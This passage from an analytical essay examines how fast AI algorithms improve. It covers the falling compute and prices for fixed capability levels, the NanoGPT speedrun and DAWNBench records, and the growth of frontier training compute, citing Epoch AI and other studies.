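| 30 | 17× | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 |
| 35 | 26× | 5 | January – September 2025 |
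| 40 | 16× | 6 | January – September 2025 |
| 45 | 30,000× | 6 | February – September 2025 |
| 50 | 2.1× | 2 | August – September 2025 |
| 55 | 11× | 2 | August – September 2025 |
| 60 | 5.7× | 2 | August – September 2025 |

The median of these rates is 16 times a year. Scher also calculated an average on a logarithmic scale, giving more weight to the levels with better data and none to the top three. The result was 57 times a year, which the title rounds to 60. Leaving out just the 45-point level, with the same weights, lowers that average to about 25.

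The 45-point level also shows how the method can go wrong. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach it, in February 2025, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute. As with Grok 4 and GPT-5, the first model probably used more compute than it needed, so the line starts too high.

A critic in the online discussion of the analysis argued that the main problem was two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which skewed the result because their developers had made up for weak methods with a great deal of compute. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the two models did not explain the high rates, but still thought the method unreliable, since its results ranged from about 2 to 30,000 and depended on choices that shouldn't matter much.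 By the end, the critic agreed with Scher that 3 times a year was too low for this kind of progress.

Errors in the compute figures probably also make the method overstate the rate. It always picks the model with the lowest compute, so it tends to pick models whose compute is underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200-fold a year because of a few such errors, which Scher then corrected. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

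Scher and the critic also made forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, had scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026, the least training compute needed to reach 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. The critic, relying largely on Scher's data, predicted about 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold reduction, with an 80% interval of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. The date has passed, but neither seems to have published a result. Checking the forecasts would require a reliable compute estimate for a small, efficient model and its score on the same version of the index, but Scher expected the index's mix of tests to change.

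### Catching up and moving the frontier

MIRI's figure is so much higher than the baseline partly because it measures catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match a level that an earlier model has already reached. Frontier progress is measured by how much more compute developers would have needed to reach today's best level with last year's methods. Catch-up progress is fairly easy to observe, since both the earlier model and the later one that needed less compute exist. Measuring frontier progress is harder because it means estimating the compute for a training run that nobody carried out.

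A government that regulates only training runs above a certain amount of compute needs to know the catch-up rate, which determines how quickly smaller runs can produce equally dangerous models. Someone asking how much the best models would improve if compute stopped growing needs the frontier rate instead.

Three things can make catch-up look faster than progress at the frontier. The first is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one whose training compute normally isn't counted. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of an earlier language model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Scher counts distillation as real progress because developers who want to catch up can use existing models to do so. That is reasonable when estimating how much compute others need to copy an ability, but it helps little in estimating how much anyone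 would have needed to reach that ability first.

Reasoning training also lowers the measured training compute, but the model uses more compute at inference instead. In one of Scher's own checks, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B took about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and surpassed it on benchmarks. It also generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. Reasoning does not explain the whole saving, because the two models were also very close in ability before post-training.

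Finally, developers can tune models to well-known benchmarks. The index favors newer models because it includes tasks, such as using software tools, that hardly anyone trained models to do two years earlier. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues tested for tuning by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with ones they don't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks, about the gain from doubling training compute, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tuning on that scale could noticeably inflate an estimate of 3 times a year, but it could not explain an estimate of 60 times a year.

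Mertens and colleagues' data also show the gap between the two kinds of progress. Among major developers, the least compute used to reach a score of 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guesses, fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. The improvement shared across developers over about the same period was only 7.5-fold. The model that used the least compute at each date benefits from its developer's particular strengths, and perhaps from a larger model it learned from, while the shared figure averages over all developers. At the frontier, the amount of compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The compute figures for some leading models are unofficial estimates, but compute remained the main factor when Mertens and colleagues left these out.

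Catch-up can also be measured in time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a score of 144.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the *Rosetta Stone* method to new data. That is level with OpenAI's o4-mini, released five months earlier. From January to May 2026, the best models with freely available weights trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, Epoch AI found. Many of the companies behind open models have much less compute than their rivals. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Short delays despite such a gap are consistent with fast catch-up, but they don't give a rate, because a company's total spending is a poor guide to the compute used for any one model.

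### A best guess of ten times a year

Anson Ho, who co-wrote both the 2024 paper and *Rosetta Stone*, reviewed these estimates for Epoch AI in 2026. The error bars on the pre-training estimates run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho thinks Whitfill's objection could be devastating for the 2024 estimate, but still considers progress of several times a year likely, because different methods support this and it fits what AI companies report. Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

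That guess is higher than the baseline of 3 partly because it includes post-training. There is very little public data on post-training compute, so nobody has measured this part well. Anthropic has informally estimated 3 times a year for post-training. Multiplying that by 3 for pre-training gives 9, but Anthropic gave no reasoning for its figure and Ho puts little weight on it. Ho and Whitfill have since argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise. In an experiment, researchers could choose the compute and methods themselves, which would remove the selection problem.

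Ho also compares two OpenAI models trained with the same amount of compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Ho uses earlier GPT models to estimate how MMLU scores rise with pre-training compute, and then how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The estimate is about 30 to 3,000 times as much, which is a gain of 2 to 5 times a year over the five years. This is a single pair of models on a single test, and some of the gain comes from extra inference compute, because gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers.

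## How fast does the cost of running a model at a fixed level fall?

Companies rarely publish how much compute their models use to answer a question, but most publish prices, so studies of how fast inference gets cheaper mostly track prices. For a fixed level of ability, one large study from 2026 found that prices fell about 40% a year, and another found that they fell 13-fold a year. Some estimates for single tests are far higher. A lower price doesn't always mean less compute, because chips also get cheaper and sellers can accept less profit.

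### What goes into a price

The price of an answer has three parts, which multiply:

price per answer = compute per answer × hardware cost per FLOP × markup.

The markup is the price divided by what it costs the seller to run the model. At a markup of 2, half the price is left after running costs. At a markup below 1, the seller loses money on every answer.

Suppose an answer sold for 1 cent last year. Since then, better methods have cut the compute it needs to a third, the hardware cost per FLOP has fallen by a factor of 1.5, and competition has reduced the markup from 2 times cost to 1.2 times. The price falls by a factor of 3 × 1.5 × 1.67 = 7.5, to 0.13 cents, though the compute has fallen only threefold. The fall in compute is therefore the fall in price divided by the other two factors. A constant markup, whatever its size, doesn't affect how fast the price falls.

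Sellers usually charge per million tokens rather than per answer. If the price per token falls to a third but a reasoning model writes ten times as many tokens, the answer costs more than three times as much. A study that tracks only the price per token can miss this increase.

### The cheapest way to reach a score

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, measures the cost per question on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each benchmark and date, Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score across different models, reasoning settings and token limits. This cost fell by about 47% a quarter. After a year, about 8% of the original cost remains (0.53^4), a 13-fold fall.

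Roodman and Bye's summary of the study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), reports that costs fell faster in mathematics (50–52% a quarter, or 16- to 19-fold a year) than in games (39–43% a quarter, or 7- to 10-fold a year). The pace was also uneven. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

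The most striking example in the summary is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. A model from OpenAI's o3 series, released on 31 January 2025, could score 75% at an average cost of about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored just as well for $0.0004 per question. Roodman and Bye put the fall at 725-fold, or a factor of about 80 per year. The average is a factor of 13 per year, and this fall was probably faster in part because prices tend to drop fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score.

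The benchmark data go back only to 2023. Roodman and Bye also write that the price has fallen 13-fold a year for five years, starting when OpenAI fully released GPT-3 in November 2021, but the evidence for the first part of that period is coarser. In the one price series from an earlier Epoch AI study that goes back that far, the price of matching GPT-3's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 10-fold a year. That is close to Roodman and Bye's estimate, although it covers only one score that is easy to reach and measures the price per token rather than per question.

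The same study found that the cost fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The evidence for the figure of 900 is weak because it comes from a line fitted to just four models that matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond within seven months. A rate fitted to such a short period can be far from the rate over a full year.

### From prices to compute

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, first posted in November 2025, tried to work out how much of the fall in price comes from better methods. They collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of the testing company Artificial Analysis, using the cheapest provider of each model. Multiplying these prices by the number of tokens a model used on a benchmark gave the cost of the whole test, including any reasoning. They then fitted, for each benchmark,

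ln(cost) = a + b × ln(s/(1 − s)) + c × t,

where s is the score as a fraction and t is time in years. At a fixed score, the cost falls by a factor of e^(−c) a year. Their main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and cost.

The cost fell 5.3 times a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 times a year on practice papers for AIME, an American mathematics competition. Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as 5 to 10 times a year. To get from there to the compute, they took the following steps:

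1. Start with the yearly fall in cost for all models.
2. Repeat the calculation with open models only. Anyone can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them.
3. Divide by the yearly improvement in hardware. They used an estimate that the same chip performance gets 30% cheaper each year, which is a factor of 1/0.7 = 1.43.

| | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
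| Yearly fall in cost, all models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Yearly fall in cost, open models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Hardware improvement | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| What remains | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The remaining factor of about 3 is the paper's estimate of algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score. It is close to the usual estimate for training compute. The 90% intervals are wide, from 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 for AIME.

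Dividing the first row by the second gives a rough estimate of how fast markups fall, 1.2 times a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 times on AIME. This assumes that open and closed models improve at the same underlying rate. If closed models improved faster in mathematics for technical reasons, this method would wrongly count the difference as a fall in markups. Open models may also not sell exactly at cost. For example, a provider may set one price that covers fast responses, even though serving customers who can wait would cost it less. Such gaps between price and cost don't affect the rate as long as they stay about the same.

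The factor of 3 also applies only to the models that gave the best score for their price, so it is the rate for someone who always picks the cheapest adequate model. Across all open models, the cost on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than the improvement in hardware alone would predict. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers had other goals, such as speed or other abilities.

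### How much do better chips explain?

In newer data from Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of AI chips rose by 49% a year after inflation from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined peak performance of the chips sold by the amount buyers spent on them. Dividing by 1.49 instead of 1.43 hardly changes the result, which becomes 3.1 times a year on both benchmarks.

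But performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Most of the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied falls in the faster phase, and dividing by 2 to account for this would leave 2.3 times a year. That is probably too low, because providers keep running older chips, so the average chip in use improves later than the average chip sold.

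Two features of the chip data also affect how to read the remainder. The prices include Nvidia's profit, so a fall in its margin would look like better hardware. The performance measure multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each. If a provider moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, the same chip can do about twice as many operations, but its measured performance stays the same. The cost of an answer may halve even though the model performs as many operations as before, and the subtraction leaves that saving in the remainder, where it is attributed to algorithms.

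Peak performance can understate how much new chips improve inference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Any hardware gain that the peak figure misses is also counted in the remainder attributed to algorithms. The factor of 3 is therefore better read as the combined effect of everything except chip prices and markups than as a measure of FLOP alone.

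For some models, the compute can be estimated directly. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and scored 43.9% on MMLU. Llama 3.2 3B, released in September 2024, has about 3 billion and scored 64%. By the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token, Llama 3.2 3B needs about 58 times less compute per token. In Epoch AI's price data, the price per token fell 750-fold between the two models. Over nearly three years, compute per token fell about 4-fold a year and price about 10-fold a year. Neither model writes out its reasoning before answering, so the number of tokens per answer should be similar.

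Dividing 750 by 58 leaves a factor of 13 for hardware and markups. If chips improved 1.43-fold a year, they account for a factor of 2.8. The remaining factor of 4.7 must come from lower markups or from software that keeps the chips busier. This is a single comparison, and since the smaller model scored well above GPT-3, an even smaller one might have matched GPT-3. Still, the comparison gives a rate for compute in the same range as the subtraction, without separating open models from closed ones.

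The same corrections can be applied roughly to the 13-fold yearly fall in Roodman's study. Dividing by 1.49 for hardware leaves 8.7. Dividing again by the fall in markups implied by Gundlach and colleagues' figures, a factor of 1.2 to 2.5, leaves a fall of about 3.5 to 7 times a year. The two studies cover different periods and tests, so this result shows only the rough size of the correction, and its margin of error is unknown.

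### Could sellers' losses explain the fall?

Investors have put large sums into AI companies, which lets the companies sell at a loss. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr argued that better technology therefore explains only part of the fall in prices, and that adding the losses back would make the price curve much flatter.

Selling at a loss can make prices understate costs, but it makes prices fall faster than costs only if the losses grow relative to running costs. If sellers went from charging twice what it costs to run their models to charging half over three years, the ratio of price to cost would fall fourfold, or by a factor of about 1.6 a year. A 13-fold yearly fall in price would then still include an 8-fold yearly fall in cost. The ratio would have to shrink by a factor of more than 2,000 in three years to explain the whole fall in price.

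Company accounts include the cost of training new models, so they don't show how large the subsidy is. A company can lose money overall while charging more for each answer than it costs to produce. The prices of open models are more informative, because a provider that hosts someone else's model has no training costs to recover. These prices fell by a factor of 4.6 to 4.7 a year, so subsidies from the leading developers cannot be the main reason for the fall, although the hosts may be running at a loss too.

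Markups are a bigger concern over short periods. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first developer to reach a level of performance can charge a premium until competitors catch up. When prices drop 725-fold in under 18 months, part of the drop may be the loss of that premium.

### Why price indices fall more slowly

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures AI prices the way statistical agencies measure inflation, by following the prices of many products rather than finding the cheapest way to reach a score. It uses 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the list price of the same model fell by only about 7% a year, while the price per token at a fixed level of capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

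An August 2026 version of the paper gave 10% and 52%. That version included one month of prices from a different source, and Zhu later concluded that the month's sharp fall came from the change of source.

The first index follows each model's own price from month to month. Sellers seldom change it. They release a new model instead, often at about the price of the one it surpasses, and an index that follows existing models misses the improvement. To capture it, Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability scale and fitted

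ln(price) = a + b × capability + d_t,

where d_t is a separate term for each month. The change in d_t gives the change in price at constant capability, which comes to a fall of 0.51 a year on the logarithmic scale, or 40%. The average list price actually rose by 0.07 a year on that scale, while the higher capability of the models on sale was worth a fall of 0.58. The whole decline therefore came from better models and none of it from lower average prices.

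*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found the same pattern with faster rates. The price at constant capability, speed and other features falls by 71% a year, while the price of the same model falls by 14%. When the same-model price index gives more weight to heavily used models, it rises by about 11% a year, because the prices of two popular models rose from low launch prices.

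| Source | What it follows | Price counted per | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a score | Question | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Models with the best score for their price | Benchmark run | 5–12× |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Models weighted by use | Token | 3.4× |
| Zhu | Models counted equally | Token | 1.7× |
| Zhu | The same model over time | Token | 1.07× |

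Much of the difference comes from which models each study counts. If ten equally capable models each cost $10 per million tokens and an eleventh, just as capable, arrives at $0.10, the cheapest price falls 100-fold, but the geometric mean falls by only 34%. Roodman's method measures the first decline and Zhu's something closer to the second. Both are valid, because a buyer who can switch freely cares about the cheapest model, while an agency adjusting economic output for inflation needs the prices of everything on sale.

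That cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhu also followed the cheapest models. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell by 37% a year. Above the 75th percentile, it fell by 57% a year, a factor of 2.3, which is still far from 13. However, these thresholds cover broad groups of models, and the series starts in 2025, not 2023. Because it tracks price per token, it also misses any savings from models that need fewer tokens to answer a question.

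For 56 models with usage data from 2025, the quality-adjusted price fell 7-fold in a year if all models are weighted equally, and about 21-fold if they are weighted by usage. The models' own list prices did not fall over that year, so the decline came from new models that offered more capability for the money. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, so it is weak evidence about the market as a whole.

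Half of the index's total change came in February and September 2025, when several cheap and capable models first appeared in the data. From January to July 2026 the index didn't fall at all. An annual rate calculated from such a short and uneven period is a poor basis for a forecast.

### Are benchmark questions real work?

A cheap model can match an expensive one on a test and still be worse at the actual task. Tuning models to benchmarks, or training them on leaked questions, can make both the price of an ability and the compute needed to train it seem to fall faster than they have.

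Zhu looked for signs of this in the benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale. Six of the nine that could be tested gave different results for models with the same overall capability but different release years. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, but so could other changes between years. Leaving out the six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated value of the capability differences between them, and the estimated price decline shrank from 40% to 29% a year. With two other ways of handling measurement error, it shrank from 53% to 30% and from 59% to 32%.

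One reader of Roodman and Bye's summary expected the cost of finished work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year, because it also includes retries, the software around the model, automatic checks and the time of the person who approves the result. For example, if a task needs $1 of AI and $5 of a person's time, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI reduces the total by only 15%, from $6 to about $5.08. The amount of compute that a task needs doesn't depend on the person's time, but it does include retries and automatic checks, which are extra runs of the model.

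Coding tests are closer to paid work than exam questions are, and the cost of reaching a fixed score on them has also fallen quickly. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, tracked this cost on two tests. On one, Aider Polyglot, it halved every 1.0 to 2.4 months, depending on how the trend line was fitted. That is equivalent to a fall of between about 30-fold and more than 3,000-fold over a year, so the data support a rapid fall but not any particular rate. The record for this test was also short, and many small, cheap models had no results.

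Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software projects, falls by a factor of 4.7 a year. The estimate is based on only 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to an increase of almost 50%.

Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task by multiplying each model's list price by the number of tokens it used on a standard set of tests. The result was inconclusive because every interval included no change. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study. Monthly token counts for the same tasks would make the comparison possible.

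## Do the savings on one task shrink as the task gets older?

The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches that level. Roodman and Bye report that it falls 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. Compounded over a year, these rates are 75-fold and 4.7-fold falls. Roodman and Bye's overall figure of 13-fold a year lies in between because it combines performance levels that were first reached at different times.

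The savings measured by price shrink as a task gets older. Whether the savings in compute also shrink depends on why the price falls more slowly over time.

### Premiums, easy gains and lost interest

Roodman and Bye suggest one explanation, an early price premium that competition later removes. Prices of open models fit this explanation. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* sorted models by MMLU score and found that prices of openly licensed models fell much less than prices overall, and at more similar rates across score levels.

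But a premium would have to be very large to explain the whole slowdown. In the first quarter, the price falls to 34% of its starting value instead of the 68% that the later rate would give, so markups would have to halve in three months. If this extra fall shrank evenly to nothing over two years, markups would fall 16-fold in total, and a company that ended up selling at cost would have started by charging 16 times its running costs. Falling markups probably explain only part of the slowdown.

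Developers may also make the easiest savings first. The first model to reach a score is often one of the largest of its time, from a developer who cared more about the score than the cost. Others can then reach the same score with a smaller model, distillation or fewer reasoning tokens. After that, further savings need new ideas. In Epoch AI's earlier study of prices, the fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI was less sure that those would last.

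The savings may instead shrink because developers lose interest in the task. Few companies now compete to match GPT-3 as cheaply as possible, and when an answer costs $0.0004, halving the price matters to few buyers. Prices level off whether developers run out of ideas or stop looking for them, so we can't tell from prices which happened. A better test is a task that people keep working on.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

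The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024) set the target at a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, which means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27 on (geometric) average. Andrej Karpathy had reached that loss in 45 minutes with a copy of the smallest GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

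The first four rows of the table use the contest's dated records, except the June 2026 time, which comes from Backlist (2026), a site that collects links to AI news. The final time comes from *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026).

| Period | Record time (seconds) | Speed-up | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 – 26 January 2025 | 2,700 → 176 | 15.3× | 60× |
| 26 January – 13 July 2025 | 180 → 172 | 1.05× | 1.1× |
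| 13 July – 24 October 2025 | 172 → 141 | 1.22× | 2.0× |
| 24 October 2025 – 11 June 2026 | 141 → 77.3 | 1.82× | 2.6× |
| 11 June – 28 October 2026 | 77.3 → 6.7 | 11.5× | about 600× |

The second row starts at 180 seconds because the organisers changed the timing rules and retimed the January record. The yearly rates only serve to compare periods of different lengths, and nobody should expect a 600-fold gain in the next year.

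Progress almost stopped in early 2025 and then sped up in every later period. In a discussion of *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, which describes the records of summer and autumn 2025, one commenter admitted they had thought the contest was saturated after its 15-fold gain. A slowing curve fitted to the data in mid-2025 would have predicted almost no further gains, but the record has since fallen by a factor of more than 25.

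### Was the early burst real progress?

The 60-fold rate in the first row overstates how fast new methods appeared, because contestants used up a backlog of several years of techniques in eight months. Karpathy's baseline followed a 2019 design, and many of the early records came from adding techniques that other researchers had published since then, such as a better way to represent the positions of words.

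*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Hans Gundlach, 2026) therefore spreads the contest's gains over the whole period since 2019. The total gain was about 30-fold when Gundlach wrote, or 1.6-fold a year over seven years. Spreading out the backlog in this way also removes the apparent slowdown. The 15.3-fold gain up to January 2025 becomes about 1.6-fold a year over six years, and the gain from then until June 2026 is about 1.8-fold a year.

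A second version of the contest, with a model of 350 million parameters instead of 124 million, had an even sharper early drop in training time. Its baseline took 5.8 hours. Jordan scaled up the methods from the smaller contest and reached the target in 29.3 minutes, a 12-fold gain in one step. The next six records, up to April 2025, together cut the time by only another factor of 1.2. Nearly all of the gain on this new task came from work on an older one. If the same happens with commercial models, the compute needed for a newly reached level of performance can fall very quickly at first, because developers can apply many methods they already have.

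Seconds are a fairly good measure of compute for most of the contest's history. By October 2025, the fastest program needed 0.73 billion training tokens instead of 10 billion, a 14-fold reduction, while the time had fallen 19-fold. Gundlach used AI models to estimate the FLOP of each record and found that nearly all of the speedup came from using fewer FLOP. Everything else, such as keeping the chips busier, made the program only about 1.1 times faster. These estimates don't cover the large jumps of autumn 2026.

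### The jump to 6.7 seconds

Most records since January 2025 have cut the time by less than 3%, but the last two cut it by much more. The first of these two combined several changes, including simpler arithmetic, a shallower network and a large table of word sequences, and cut the time from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds. Brunborg's record then cut it to 6.7 seconds. Together they made training 10 times faster, while all the earlier records combined made it 40 times faster.

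Brunborg used the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text. For each short sequence of tokens, the table lists the tokens that most often come next. The model receives these as extra input and learns how much weight to give them. It no longer has to learn every common phrase itself, and it can predict even a passage of *Moby-Dick* that appears only a few times in the table's source text.

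This can fairly count as a better method, since the average loss still meets the target. But the table draws on about 50 times as much text as the October 2025 program trained on, and the model needs the table to make predictions as well as to train. A model with hints does much better on text that the table covers, so if its average loss is the same as an ordinary model's, it must do worse on the rest, and the fixed score doesn't show this change in ability. Even without Brunborg's record, the time fell from 77.3 to 39.9 seconds between June and October 2026, a faster rate than in any period since the first.

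Gains in the contest also shrank within a single line of work. In October 2024, Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that adjusts a network's parameters during training), cut the record time by 21%. In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* described two weeks in which AI agents looked for further improvements in a separate track that allows changes only to the optimizer and a few related settings. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of chip time, the agents had cut the number of training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930. Contestants made large gains again when they changed a different part of the system, such as the idle processors.

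It is less clear how much of this applies to large models. *Modded-NanoGPT* says some of the tricks probably won't work at larger scales. When Jordan used the methods of 18 October 2024 to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training was 2.5 times cheaper than with Karpathy's baseline. The same methods sped up training of the small model by a factor of at least 3.4. Gundlach expects the contest to reach a limit eventually, but thinks training could become several orders of magnitude more efficient first. As run times shrink, loading data and preparing the chips take up a larger share of the total, so Gundlach recommends counting FLOP and training tokens instead of seconds.

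### One-off savings in DAWNBench

An older contest, DAWNBench, shows how misleading an early rate of savings can be. Stanford researchers started it in 2017 to compare the time and cost of training a network to roughly ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, and the lowest cost fell 184-fold within about a year.

Better algorithms can explain only a small part of that. In Hernandez and Brown's data, the compute needed to reach ResNet-50's accuracy fell 10-fold over four years, or about 1.8-fold a year. If it fell at that rate during the contest, other causes, mainly cheaper cloud computing and better use of the hardware, account for the remaining factor of about 100. The first entries were also easy to beat, because nobody had yet tried hard to make them cheap.

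Savings from better use of hardware have a fixed limit. A chip that runs at 10% of its peak speed can get at most ten times faster, and after that only a better chip or less arithmetic will help. The NanoGPT contest started from code that already used its chips well, which is probably why Gundlach found so little gain from better hardware use in the contest.

### How long can progress on one problem last?

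Deep learning is too young to show what happens to a task over several decades, but older parts of computer science have longer records. One of the best records is for mixed-integer programming, which means finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to assign to each route. The programs that solve these problems doubled in speed about every 13 months for 21 years, which made them several hundred thousand times faster, not counting gains from faster computers. Developers kept finding savings on the same kind of problem for far longer than any deep learning benchmark has existed.

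Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covers a wider range of areas, including chess programs, factoring large numbers and physics simulation. The gains from better algorithms were typically 50% to 100% as large as the gains from better hardware, and they came mostly from many small improvements.

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) found that progress was much more uneven. They collected 113 families of algorithms, each solving one type of problem, and traced how the number of steps in the best known method grows with the size of the problem. About half of the families had improved little or not at all since the first method. Around 14% had improved so much that people could use them in new ways. These counts are theoretical worst cases, so they leave out the gains from practical tuning, which made up much of the progress in mixed-integer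 programming.

A task's age alone is therefore a poor guide to how much more compute can be saved on it. The compute needed to match AlexNet's score on ImageNet also supports this. It fell 44-fold in total, at about 1.9-fold a year in the first 27 months and about as fast in the last 25.

### Which tasks have a record at all?

Researchers can measure progress only on tasks with past records, and people keep records for problems they care about. Airlines and manufacturers pay for faster planning software, so its developers had a reason to work on it for decades and publish their speed-ups. Hernandez and Brown likewise chose tasks that had received a great deal of effort. The measured tasks therefore improve faster than a typical task, which is a form of selection bias. If half of all tasks became twice as efficient each year and the rest stayed the same, a study of the improving half would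 find a yearly gain of a factor of 2, while the geometric mean for all tasks would be about 1.4.

Sherry and Thompson reduced this bias by taking their families from textbooks and research papers instead of looking for well-known successes. Their sample is the least selective of these, and it has the most families with no progress. It still leaves out problems that nobody thought worth putting in a textbook.

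The bias also affects estimates of how quickly progress slows. People stop entering a contest when it stalls, so long records survive mainly where improvement continued, which makes lasting progress look more common than it is. But an abandoned record can also hide progress. OpenAI's public list of efficient image classifiers has no entries after 2020, which shows only that people stopped submitting results. Even active contests list only successful attempts, so a steady series of records can hide a growing number of failures. Prime Intellect's count of 10,000 runs for a 2% gain is unusual because most record holders never report how many runs they tried.

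## How fast is the total growing?

The compute needed for a given task has fallen, but the compute that developers buy and use has grown by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 5 a year. The rate depends on whether we count the largest training runs, a single company's compute or all the world's AI chips. Company totals and the world's chip capacity have kept growing quickly, while the largest training runs have grown much less steadily since 2024. These figures are for compute that developers bought or used, which may be more than their results required.

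### The largest training runs

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, both then at OpenAI, estimated that the compute of the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, a figure Hernandez and Brown later used. That is an average of about 8-fold a year. Growth has been slower since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 5-fold a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, or about 10,000-fold in total. The factor of 4.1 that Gundlach and colleagues cite is for a broader group of notable models.

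A training run's compute depends on how fast its chips work together and how long the run lasts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and finds that performance doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. On a logarithmic scale, a third of fivefold annual growth is a factor of 5^(1/3), or 1.7. Together, faster machines and longer runs multiply training compute by 2.5 × 1.7 = 4.3 a year, close to the measured fivefold growth.

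Training costs have risen more slowly than compute, about 3.5-fold a year, because a dollar buys more computing each year. Dividing the 5-fold yearly growth in compute by 3.5 gives 1.43, which matches the yearly hardware improvement that Gundlach and colleagues used in their study of prices.

The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is Grok 4, from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 by December 2026. A larger run may well exist, since companies rarely publish their training compute and outside estimates take time. Epoch AI's list of findings is also out of date on the largest data center, and the one it names has less than half the capacity of the current largest.

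### A pause after GPT-4.5

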